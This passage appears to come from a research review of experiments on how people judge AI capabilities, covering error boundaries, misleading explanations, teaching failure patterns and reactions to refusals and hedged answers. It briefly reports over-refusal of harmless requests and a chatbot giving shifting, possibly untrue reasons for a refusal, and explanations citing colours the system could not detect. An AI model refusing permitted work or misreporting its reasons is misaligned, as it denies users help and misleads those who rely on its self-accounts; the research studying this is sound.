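The score also penalises good models even when users are well calibrated. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 40%, and a user who cannot tell which questions each will get wrong assigns those same probabilities to every question. At the 99% threshold, the better model scores about 0.22 and the worse one about 0.60, although the user is not overconfident about either. GPT-4 also ranks last at 99% on a second measure in the paper's appendix, but that measure has the same flaw. The theoretical point still holds, but the scores do not show that GPT-4 misled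 people more than smaller models did. All eight models are also several generations old.

Individual cases are more convincing. After seeing a model answer a question correctly, respondents became more confident that it would correctly answer related questions that Llama-2 70B, an openly available model, got wrong. For example, Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic problem, and it tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

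### Beliefs about mathematics problems

The survey questions differed in subject as well as difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux used only mathematics problems so that they could test whether people assume that problems that are harder for humans are also harder for AI. Participants solved ten school problems and estimated the chance that another solver had solved each one. The other solver was ChatGPT 3.5 for 911 participants and a randomly chosen person for 222. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty.

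On average, participants expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time and a person 64%. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, so participants overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. For every 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates fell by 3 points for ChatGPT and by nearly 7 for a person.

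The smaller effect for ChatGPT could mean that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto it. It could also mean that they thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics, since difficulty affects a strong performer less. The researchers compared the estimates for ChatGPT with those from the most optimistic tenth of participants who judged people. As problems got harder, both sets of estimates fell at almost the same rate, which supports the second explanation, at least in part.

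Participants then estimated performance on one of the hardest problems, saw the result of another problem, and revised their estimate. As the ability model predicts, failure on an easy problem lowered expectations for ChatGPT more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard problem raised them more than success on an easy one. Difficulty had a much smaller effect for failures than for successes. Among the problems shown as failures, about 9% of people failed the easy ones and 77% failed the hard ones. Across that range, the regression implies that an easy failure lowered expectations for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a hard failure (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 9 points). The corresponding difference between hard and easy successes was about 13 points.

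Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may also have generalised directly between problems that seemed alike. Failure on an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, but participants were predicting the result on a hard problem, which the easy one does not resemble. The experiment may therefore understate how much failure on an easy problem lowers expectations for other easy tasks.

Several other experiments confirm that people predict AI less accurately than they predict other people. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students played a game in which they landed a spacecraft. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by a human and an AI, and guessed whether each landing would succeed. When they knew who was playing, they correctly predicted 65.9% of the human's failures but only 54.2% of the AI's, barely better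 than guessing. They believed they had predicted both equally well. The AI tended to leave the landing area and slide back across the ground, while people usually steadied the craft above the pad before landing.

This gap does not seem to come from the label "AI". Another group in the landing experiment did not know who was playing and still predicted the human better than the AI. In a small follow-up by Vafa and colleagues, respondents knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. Their beliefs still matched the people's performance more closely than the AI systems'.

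People misjudge AI systems' choices as well as their abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared people's own choices with their predictions of what generative AI and other people would choose. Participants projected their own choices onto AI about as much as onto other people, but their average predictions were substantially more accurate for other people, because a person's own choices are a better guide to other people's choices than to an AI system's.

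### All-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux use a mathematical model to show why users who judge an AI by what people find difficult may not correct this mistake, even with experience. In the model, an employer decides whether to use people or AI for an easy task and for a hard one, and learns only from the results of the tasks they delegate. The employer knows how able people are but must work out how able the AI is.

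In their experiment, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best choice is to use the AI only for the hard problems. But an employer who does this and fully projects human difficulty onto the AI would infer, using the Rasch formula from the previous section, that a system that solves 66% of the hard problems should solve about 96% of the easy ones. The employer would therefore give it the easy problems too.

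On the easy problems, AI again succeeds only 66% of the time. The employer still assumes that a single level of ability explains both results, and the best-fitting level implies success rates of about 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both are higher than the human rates, so the employer keeps using AI for everything. An employer who had started by giving AI only the easy problems would make the opposite mistake. They would see it do worse than people, infer that it could solve only 14% of the hard problems, and stop using it.

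Under full projection, an employer therefore never keeps using AI for only one kind of task, even when that is the best choice. Using no AI can always last, because the employer sees no results that could contradict their pessimism. A similar result holds in Gans's model for improvements in areas that a user never tries.

To test the prediction, the researchers had participants choose 60 times between a person and an AI to solve a problem, half the time on each kind of problem, and see whether their pick succeeded. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. One group used "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo that appeared to type its answers. The other used a "black box" described without reference to humans. The researchers expected the black box to discourage people from assuming that problems hard for humans would also be hard for the AI.

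In the human-like condition, 34% of participants chose AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box condition. In the human-like condition, 55% made the best choice, using AI only for hard problems, compared with 73% in the black-box condition. The theorem rules out this choice, but most participants in the human-like condition made it. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case, and most people either do not project human difficulty onto AI completely or can learn to stop.

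The evidence for the effect of presentation is also imprecise. These figures come from groups of 59 and 58 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in full adoption runs from about 4 to 35 percentage points. In an earlier sample, with groups of 150 and 159, full adoption was also lower with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. The researchers suspected that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so in the second sample they labelled the problems "grade school" or "high school".

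The black box also lowered participants' initial expectations, which could have reduced adoption even if they projected just as much. But the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers controlled for those expectations. Participants who used the black box were also less likely to assume that an AI which did well on one kind of problem would do well on the other.

Full adoption would produce only slightly fewer correct answers over the final 20 problems than the best choice, averaging 13.2 compared with 14.4. Using only people would average 10.1. With so little difference between full adoption and the best choice, some participants may have chosen AI for everything because it was simpler. The same choice could be much more harmful where failure on an easy task has serious consequences.

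### Unreasonable mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Outside mathematics, users often cannot say how hard a question is, but they can see whether a mistake makes sense. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such mistakes with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stored one and gives the stored question's answer, which people have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice about a question the user didn't ask.

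The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which Dewey had misunderstood the same question in two different ways. For example, one parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install a car seat is useless but understandable, while one about the best brand of baby food is useless and strange. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way. In each of the final five pairs, the two answers were equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed more reasonable than the other.

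In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two failures. One group saw more reasonable failures and the other saw less reasonable ones. The less reasonable failures reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more, than the more reasonable failures did. In the group that saw the more reasonable failures, 49% chose a link to Dewey over a list of articles, and 3.3% used Dewey within three weeks. In the other group, 39% chose the link and 1.3% used Dewey. The difference in use is fragile because it is based on only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second.

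The two groups should not have ended up with such different opinions of the chatbot, because all the mistakes came from the same system, which was highly accurate overall. But participants did not know how Dewey worked, and someone who sees it answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food has some reason to suspect, wrongly in this case, that it is badly built. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error either. They describe a trade-off in which relying on human experience speeds up learning but can lead to the wrong conclusion, while judging every task separately avoids this mistake but takes longer.

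### Whether easy errors do more harm

By 2025, several studies had found that errors on easy tasks are especially damaging. Besides the experiments above, Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) found that people judged a model less accurate when it erred on tasks described as "easy" rather than "difficult" or "impossible". Anthis and colleagues therefore expected the same result in their diagram experiment. Participants watched an AI tool fail on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones, then bid to use it.

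Every two additional errors lowered bids by about 3 cents. Participants who had seen easy errors bid $0.23 on average and those who had seen hard errors bid $0.25, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161). Seeing several errors rather than one did not make difficulty matter more. Easy errors lowered participants' stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard errors did (*p* = 0.036). This was a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.07.

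The bids do not contradict the mathematics experiment, because they were not sensitive enough to detect an effect as small as the one it found. Participants who saw the tool succeed 90% of the time bid only 6 cents more than those who saw it succeed 50% of the time. At that rate, the 5-point difference in beliefs that Dreyfuss and Raux found between easy and hard failures would change bids by less than a cent. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents. Their data are also compatible with a difference of about 3 cents, which is roughly how much two additional errors lowered bids.

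Averaging the bids may also have hidden an effect. Participants bid on eight new diagrams: two easier, four of medium difficulty and two harder. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on the easier ones and more on the harder ones, leaving their average about the same. Comparing bids on the easier and harder diagrams would show whether this happened.

Anthis and colleagues suggest instead that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, which made the pattern easy to spot. Participants in the mathematics experiment saw only one result, so they had no pattern to learn and had to rely on what they knew about people. The researchers propose testing this explanation by making the errors random or by linking them to something users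 would hardly notice, such as unusual characters in a label.

The type of task may matter as well. Almost everyone solved the easiest mathematics problems, and most people failed the hardest. But the diagrams had only three to seven boxes, and a person could copy even the most complex one with some patience, so participants may have seen all the tool's failures as failures on easy tasks. A tool that drew a complicated flowchart correctly and then failed to draw a single box might have produced a clearer result.

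Finally, people may be getting used to uneven capability. Dreyfuss and Raux collected their data on beliefs in December 2023, when many people had little experience with chatbots. In the diagram experiment, the difficulty of the AI's errors mattered most to participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five easy errors, they bid about 9 cents less than participants who did so more often. They also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while the other participants showed no such difference. This analysis was exploratory and compared many subgroups, although it corrected for the number of comparisons. It also measured exposure to news and stories about AI, not experience of using it. Still, someone who has often heard that chatbots miscount letters has less to learn from seeing it happen.

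## Experiments on learning and being taught where an AI fails

After their diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues suggested that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it. To test whether people can, some researchers have had participants work with one system long enough to discover its error boundary. Others have described the boundary to participants or had the system explain its answers. In all these experiments, someone who has learned where a system fails should use it less on the inputs it gets wrong and no less on the rest, while someone who has only lost trust in it uses it less on all inputs.

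### Learning by trial and error

The clearest evidence that people can learn an error boundary comes from a game in which Bansal and colleagues had online workers decide which objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin made a recommendation for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. They saw the result after every choice. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't get better at inspecting the objects themselves and could earn money only by working out when Marvin was wrong.

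Marvin's mistakes followed a rule too. In one version, it was wrong on every small circle and right on everything else. The paper traces one worker in this version who lost money on a small red circle and then began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker still accepted its advice on small blue ones and lost money on several of those before overriding it there as well. Then they accepted its advice on a small red circle and lost money again. After that, they overrode it on all small circles and made the best choice every time. Most of their wrong decisions came before round 45, in the first half of the game.

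This worker's early theories were too narrow. Bansal and colleagues call such a mental model over-fitted. They call a model that is too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects, over-generalised. The strawberry user over-generalised. The worker's example shows how someone can see the right evidence several times before finding the rule, but it is a single case, and the researchers inferred the worker's theories from clicks.

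On average, workers came closer to the best possible earnings as they played. The researchers then varied the rule, with 25 workers in each condition. Workers scored lower when the rule had two parts, for example when Marvin was wrong on both red squares and small circles. Their scores also generally fell as the objects had more visible features. One reason may be that workers had more possible rules to eliminate. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules that combine two features, such as "small circles", and five features allow 40. With three features, those 12 rules can be paired to make 66 two-part rules. For a given number of features, workers scored higher when the rule was more specific, such as small red circles instead of small circles.

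Workers also found it harder to learn where Marvin failed when its errors were less consistent. In some versions, Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but still never wrong on the others. The share of workers making the best choice still rose over time. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%. Marvin was most like a language model in this version, since a language model sometimes fails at a kind of request it usually handles well.

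The payoffs may explain part of this result. When Marvin is wrong on 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it is always right. Some workers may have noticed the pattern and decided that 1 cent was not worth the risk.

The game was also much easier to learn from than an ordinary assistant. The objects had only a few features, the rule never changed, and workers immediately found out whether Marvin had been right. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried and never found the rule, so the remaining workers make learning look more common than it was. Even so, the workers who improved did more than lose trust in Marvin, because they could earn money only by accepting its advice on some objects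 and rejecting it on others.

### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned an error boundary can be worse off after the system improves. In a companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how far an update is compatible with what users have already learned. They measured this as a share:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

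Suppose the payoffs are those of the assembly-line game, the old version is right on 80 of 100 objects, and the user knows exactly which ones. The user accepts its advice on those 80 and earns 320 cents. The new version is right on 90 objects, but these include only 72 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 90%. A user who keeps accepting advice on the same 80 objects now earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents, half as much as before, even though the system is more accurate. The new version is also right on 18 of the 20 objects the old one got wrong, but the user gains nothing because they still override its advice on those objects.

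The experiments confirmed that a more accurate but incompatible update can make a person and an AI perform worse together. On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. The researchers therefore proposed a training method that penalises new errors, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility. This method is practical for a classifier with a fixed set of test cases, but it would be harder to apply to a general assistant because a developer cannot list everything users have learned to rely on it for.

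A fully compatible update would do no harm in the example, but the user would keep earning 320 cents until they tried the AI again on the cases where it used to fail. This is the abstention trap that Gans describes. Beliefs about a model can also outlast the model in public debate. In all of these cases, the user's problem is a mental model that was accurate for a system they no longer have, not too much or too little trust in general.

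### First impressions

Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whichever order the evidence comes in, so an observer who sees an AI's failures first should end up with the same opinion as one who sees its successes first. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, tested this with 110 students and a tool that recognised activities in cooking videos. The students searched 30 videos for combinations of actions, objects and locations to decide whether a kitchen's staff followed certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some ingredients well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapple. Some students began with rules that exposed its strengths and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses, but all worked through the same rules.

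Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about whether the staff had followed the rules. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes. But these students underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and were less confident in those estimates. Estimates of its weaknesses did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers also tested whether students could predict the tool's results by showing each student 12 video stills, each paired with a search, and asking whether the tool would count the still as a match. Students were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and whether they had seen the tool's strengths or weaknesses first made no significant difference. The students who saw weaknesses first therefore probably made fewer mistakes because they relied on the tool less, not because they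 knew better where it failed.

The students may not all have seen the same evidence, because they chose their own searches. The tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches, and most students looked mainly at the matches, where they could spot false detections but not the videos the tool had missed. Nourani and colleagues think this is why they found no difference in what the groups believed about the tool's weaknesses.

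A longer experiment suggests that people can recover from a bad start. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, had 201 people complete three sessions in a week. In each session, participants twice had to find the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could search by hand or ask a system for a suggestion. The system's suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect in a given session, and eight groups covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions. Participants rated their trust in the system after each session.

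Among groups with only one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter, but trust that fades slowly could also produce a difference in this direction, because they averaged trust over all three sessions. A participant whose good session came first gave all three ratings after it, while one whose good session came last gave only one. Among groups with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. When a bad session came first and two good ones followed, trust rose after each good one.

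These participants received a bonus for coming back, but because of the hot stove effect, an ordinary user might not return after a bad first day. In the group that got only bad advice, the share who asked for a suggestion fell from 54% in the first task to 29% in the last. But the usage figures are very noisy. In the first task, before anyone had seen any advice, the share who asked ranged from 54% to 85% across the eight groups, a difference that can only be due to chance.

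Participants' use of the suggestions is more informative. Those who asked for one submitted it about 62% of the time in good sessions and 15% of the time in bad ones. Even after two bad sessions, around 70% of those who asked submitted the suggestion when it was finally right. They could check each suggested house against the list of requirements, so they could avoid the system's failures without predicting them. The study measured trust and use, so it does not show whether anyone learned when the system would be wrong.

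### Telling people where the AI fails

Users who learn from experience where an AI fails suffer the consequences of mistakes along the way. A designer can try to prevent wrong inferences by presenting the system differently, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with their "black box", or by telling people what the system gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested the second approach with 225 online workers. Each worker labelled 30 items, which were hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images or pictures of birds. One group had no help, another had an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and a third had the same AI plus descriptions of its weaknesses.

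The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items from one problem group and one of five from another. In the review task, the problem groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. Whenever a problem item appeared, the third group of workers saw a short statement, for example that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item.

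Workers with descriptions were more accurate than workers with no help on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people already scored about 90% on their own. On all three tasks, however, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of workers who had the AI without descriptions. With only about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

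The results for woodpeckers are the best evidence that the descriptions worked. Workers with only the AI labelled woodpeckers less accurately than workers with no help, because they followed its wrong answers. Workers who saw the descriptions avoided this. But on the problem reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference. This is surprising because a review could only be genuine or fake, so a worker who reversed the AI's answer every time a description appeared would have been right on seven of the ten problem items. The researchers suggest that the descriptions did not make it clear enough what workers should do.

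Cabrera and colleagues also argue that people who know an AI's weak spots rely on it more for everything else. Workers with descriptions did well on ordinary items in all three tasks, but so did workers who had the AI without descriptions, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups.

The descriptions did not change how much workers trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again, so the better results on woodpeckers did not come from a general loss of trust. The results also do not show that workers became better at predicting failures, because the warning appeared beside each problem item and workers never had to identify those items themselves. One worker who saw no descriptions did work out a pattern unaided, noticing that the AI usually got the main class of bird right but could get the subclass wrong, as it did with both wrens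 and woodpeckers.

### Explanations that hide the fault

Developers can describe only the weaknesses they know about, but users might be able to find a system's weaknesses themselves if it explained its answers. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Illusion of Competence*, using systems that answer questions about pictures. They sometimes gave the systems the pictures in greyscale, while participants always saw them in colour and did not know about the change. They kept only questions that a system answered correctly with the colour picture and incorrectly with the greyscale one, so that the missing colour accounted for each error.

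Eighty participants saw only the answers, and another 80 saw the same answers with explanations. After each answer, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials and how well it understood the scene. Participants who saw explanations rated all four abilities higher, although they should have rated colour recognition the same or lower if the explanations had revealed the fault. In the greyscale condition, the average rating for colour recognition was about 2.2 with explanations and 1.7 without.

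The explanations misled people because they mentioned colours the system could not detect. When one system was given a greyscale picture and asked what season it was, it wrongly answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It probably called the trees green because trees usually are. A participant who saw green trees in the colour version would have had no reason to suspect that the system could not detect their colour.

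Higher ratings for the other abilities were not necessarily a mistake, since the researchers had not removed any information about shape. A smaller rise for colour than for the other abilities would suggest that the explanations had helped participants notice the fault. For pictures of artificial scenes, the colour rating rose by about 0.3 points, compared with between 0.5 and 0.7 for the other abilities. For photographs, it rose by about 0.6 points, at least as much as most of the others. Even without explanations, participants rated colour recognition slightly lower than the other abilities, so the wrong answers alone had given them some idea of the fault.

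Sieker and colleagues mixed answers from different systems and both colour conditions to keep participants from getting used to one pattern, so participants, unlike the assembly-line workers, could not learn about a single system over time. They also rated the systems' abilities rather than predicting the next answer. The study shows that an explanation can make a system look more competent than it is when it makes an error, but it did not test whether explanations would mislead someone who had seen the same system fail on many questions about colour.

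The cooking-video experiment gave students time with one tool. About half of them saw explanations, such as the video segments the tool had used and the ingredients it had detected. The explanations did not significantly reduce mistakes about the kitchen rules. Students with explanations predicted the tool's output correctly 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for students without them, but were more confident in their predictions.

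Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found a similar gap between how well people think they understand a model and how well they do. They gave participants without technical training explanations of a model's individual outputs and observed how the participants built up a picture of the whole model. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. A quick test may therefore be a useful warning to someone who has only read explanations.

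### Teaching failure patterns

Descriptions can be shown beside each item only when someone has already marked the items that an AI is likely to get wrong. Users of a general assistant have to recognise such requests themselves. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried to teach this skill. They used software to find groups of questions that an AI often got wrong, had a language model describe what the questions in each group had in common, and taught participants the descriptions. The lessons improved people's accuracy when they classified images with an AI's help, but not when they answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with help from GPT-3.5.

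Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why the lessons about GPT-3.5 had disappointed. The model might have had no patterns worth teaching, the software might have described them badly, or the researchers might have measured the wrong outcome. To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they used two quantities:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors

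error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. Of the 150 questions about statistics, it gets 60 wrong and 90 right. "Statistics" then has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.67. A user who stops asking about statistics avoids 60 errors but also gives up 90 correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. With the payoffs of the assembly-line game, a user does better by avoiding any group of questions with an error ratio above 0.25.

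Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones, and found that such patterns exist. In MMLU, every mathematics subject passed the threshold for GPT-3.5. In a set of school mathematics problems labelled by the skill each one tests, five skills passed for GPT-3.5, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a newer model, only one skill passed, and it covered 11.2% of errors, so someone who learned this pattern perfectly would have no warning of the rest. If better models' remaining errors are generally this scattered, there will be less to teach about them, at least with patterns as simple as a school subject.

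The descriptions were a bigger problem. The researchers scored how closely automatically generated descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Descriptions from the method used in the disappointing experiment never averaged more than 3.25, and a description that scores 3 often leaves out something important. Scores were higher, often close to 4, when the researchers gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common.

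But poor descriptions cannot be the whole explanation, because Stringham and colleagues taught the same descriptions to 20 new participants and got a better result using a different measure. Mozannar and colleagues had measured how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help, but a person may know that the AI will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. Stringham and colleagues instead asked participants whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, and compared these choices with whether GPT-3.5 got the questions right. Participants made these choices before the lessons and again afterward, and 18 of the 20 participants did better the second time.

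The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Correct predictions before teaching | Correct predictions after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants mostly improved on subjects that the descriptions mentioned. In the four subjects where they got worse, including anatomy, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions. For machine learning and moral scenarios, nearly everyone made the wrong prediction after the lessons. A description does not specify exactly which questions it covers, so people can over-generalise from a lesson just as they can from a mistake.

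Of the attempts described here to teach people about an AI's limits, this is the only one that measured whether they became better at anticipating its failures. On average they did, but the evidence is limited. No comparison group answered the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried six online workers, but were confident that only two had understood the task. Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others, which suggests that ordinary users could benefit if someone found a way to explain the task to them.

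## Experiments on refusals, hedged answers and partial answers

In the experiments described so far, people learned about an AI from answers that were right or wrong. AIs also decline requests, express doubt and leave things out. These responses are harder to learn from, because an AI may use the same words whether or not it could have answered.

### What "I can't" can mean

The reply "I can't help with that" does not show whether the cause is inability, uncertainty or policy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify refusals by the reason the model gives. The examples in this table are invented:

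| Type of refusal | Example | What it implies about ability, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't help with that." | Nothing definite |
| Capacity-based | "I can't open web pages." | The model cannot do the task |
| Policy-based | "My guidelines don't allow this." | Nothing definite |
| Ethics-based | "This could hurt someone." | Nothing definite |

The classification has no separate category for uncertainty. Capacity-based refusals include those that cite limits of knowledge, so "I don't have enough information" falls in the same category as "I can't open web pages". Users should draw different conclusions from these two refusals, because a model without web access will fail at every request that needs it, while one that can't reliably give one date may still give another correctly.

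Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which complied fully or partly 21% of the time. Most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons for refusing, as might be expected with harmful requests. Their reasons may be different for ordinary ones. *Cannot or Should Not?*, an earlier analysis of refusals, argues that existing classifications often cover what a model should not do but ignore what it cannot do.

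When two of the researchers separately coded 100 responses, they agreed every time on the type of reason the model had given. But the reason a model gives may not be the real one. *Chatbot apologies* describes a conversation from November 2024 in which a user asked Llama 3.1 70B why it could not provide links. The model first cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source. When the user objected, it withdrew those reasons and replied that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had instructions not to give direct links, and that it had no insight into the policy. The user had no way to tell whether the real reason was ethics, ability or policy.

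### True answers, false answers and refusals

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or refuse. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people react to each. In February 2026, 599 online workers in the United States each viewed an AI's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. For each question, the researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to prepare a true answer, a false answer and a refusal in advance. Each participant saw one of the three, displayed as if the AI were typing it.

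Participants were in one of five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In each pair of groups with the same number of refusals, one saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer. The other also saw a reason, either that the AI could not find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers the AI did give were true and half were false.

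Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. On average, true answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and answers of both kinds together scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, which scored lowest. Participants also rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale, so being fooled does not fully explain why they preferred false answers to refusals.

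This preference may be weaker when people have something to lose. The participants had not chosen the questions, and believing a false answer had no consequences for them. The survey also asked how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", so refusals, which contain no answer, were almost certain to score low. In the assembly-line game, players lost four times as much for accepting a wrong recommendation as they earned for accepting a correct one, so they would have had good reason to welcome a refusal.

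Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 exchanges, average satisfaction with them rose from 1.23 without a reason to 1.91 with one. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant, so reasons probably help less when refusals are frequent. This may be because the study used only two reasons. Participants who saw four refusals read each reason twice, and it may have looked like a stock phrase the second time.

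Rare refusals slightly lowered average satisfaction even when they came with reasons. Participants who saw two explained refusals rated all 18 responses 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 in the group that saw none. A developer who chose between the two systems by their satisfaction ratings would pick the one that never refused, although half of its answers were false.

### Whether people see refusals as a sign of care

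Participants in the refusal experiment did not rate answers from the systems that refused as more accurate than answers from the system that never did, nor did they think those systems were more confident in their answers. Yet a system that refuses when it is unsure should give more reliable answers when it does respond, and research on human advisors suggests that people might infer this, because an advisor whose confidence varies between predictions can seem more expert. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people saw refusals as a sign of uncertainty about particular questions rather than a sign that the system was selective about when to answer.

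This conclusion needs a qualification because the systems that refused were not more selective. Each refusal was as likely to replace a true answer as a false one, and half of the remaining answers were still false. Participants who gave these systems no extra credit were therefore right. They could partly see this, since participants noticed on average that the false answers were less accurate.

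The experiment shows that refusals alone do not make a system's other answers seem more accurate. A test of whether people recognise real caution would need refusals that replace only false answers. For example, one system could give nine true answers and nine false ones, and another could give nine true answers, five false ones and four refusals. Excluding refusals, 50% of the first system's answers would be true, compared with 64% of the second's.

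Refusals did not significantly change participants' overall opinion of the system either, measured as the average of 13 ratings, including how competent, reliable and useful it seemed. With about 120 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale. But Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result, in which people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

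Ratings also varied with participants' need for cognitive closure, which is a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Those with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They also saw less difference in accuracy between true and false answers, so they were somewhat worse at recognising the false answers that a refusal could have spared them.

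The refusals in the experiment were either unexplained or attributed to a problem with information, so the results may not apply to refusals that cite a policy. The researchers took the higher refusal rate from a benchmark in which one model refused 23.4% of harmless requests, not from refusals in real chats. Participants could not rephrase a question or ask the system to try again. They also never predicted how the system would do on another task, which matters because someone may think a system is competent overall and still believe, after a refusal about tax, that it knows nothing about tax.

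### Different ways of saying no

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles in which a model can deny a request: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. They ran one study on requests that a model declines because of technical limits and another on requests that it declines because of policy. Participants found the baseline, a brief denial with no reason, more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

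This research distinguishes denials caused by inability from those caused by policy, as an experiment on capability beliefs would need to, but participants rated only the denials themselves. A participant could find a denial frustrating and correctly attribute it to a rule, or find it helpful and wrongly conclude that the model was incapable. A reply that redirects users may also give them less reason to ask why the model refused, since they have something else to read.

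### Expressions of doubt

A hedged answer gives the user an answer and a reason to be careful with it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Not Sure, But...* that first-person phrases like the one in the title made people less confident in a language model and less likely to rely on it, according to Nahar and colleagues.

The exact wording of a hedge makes a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the percentage of cases in which people relied on an answer introduced by each of many phrases:

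| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

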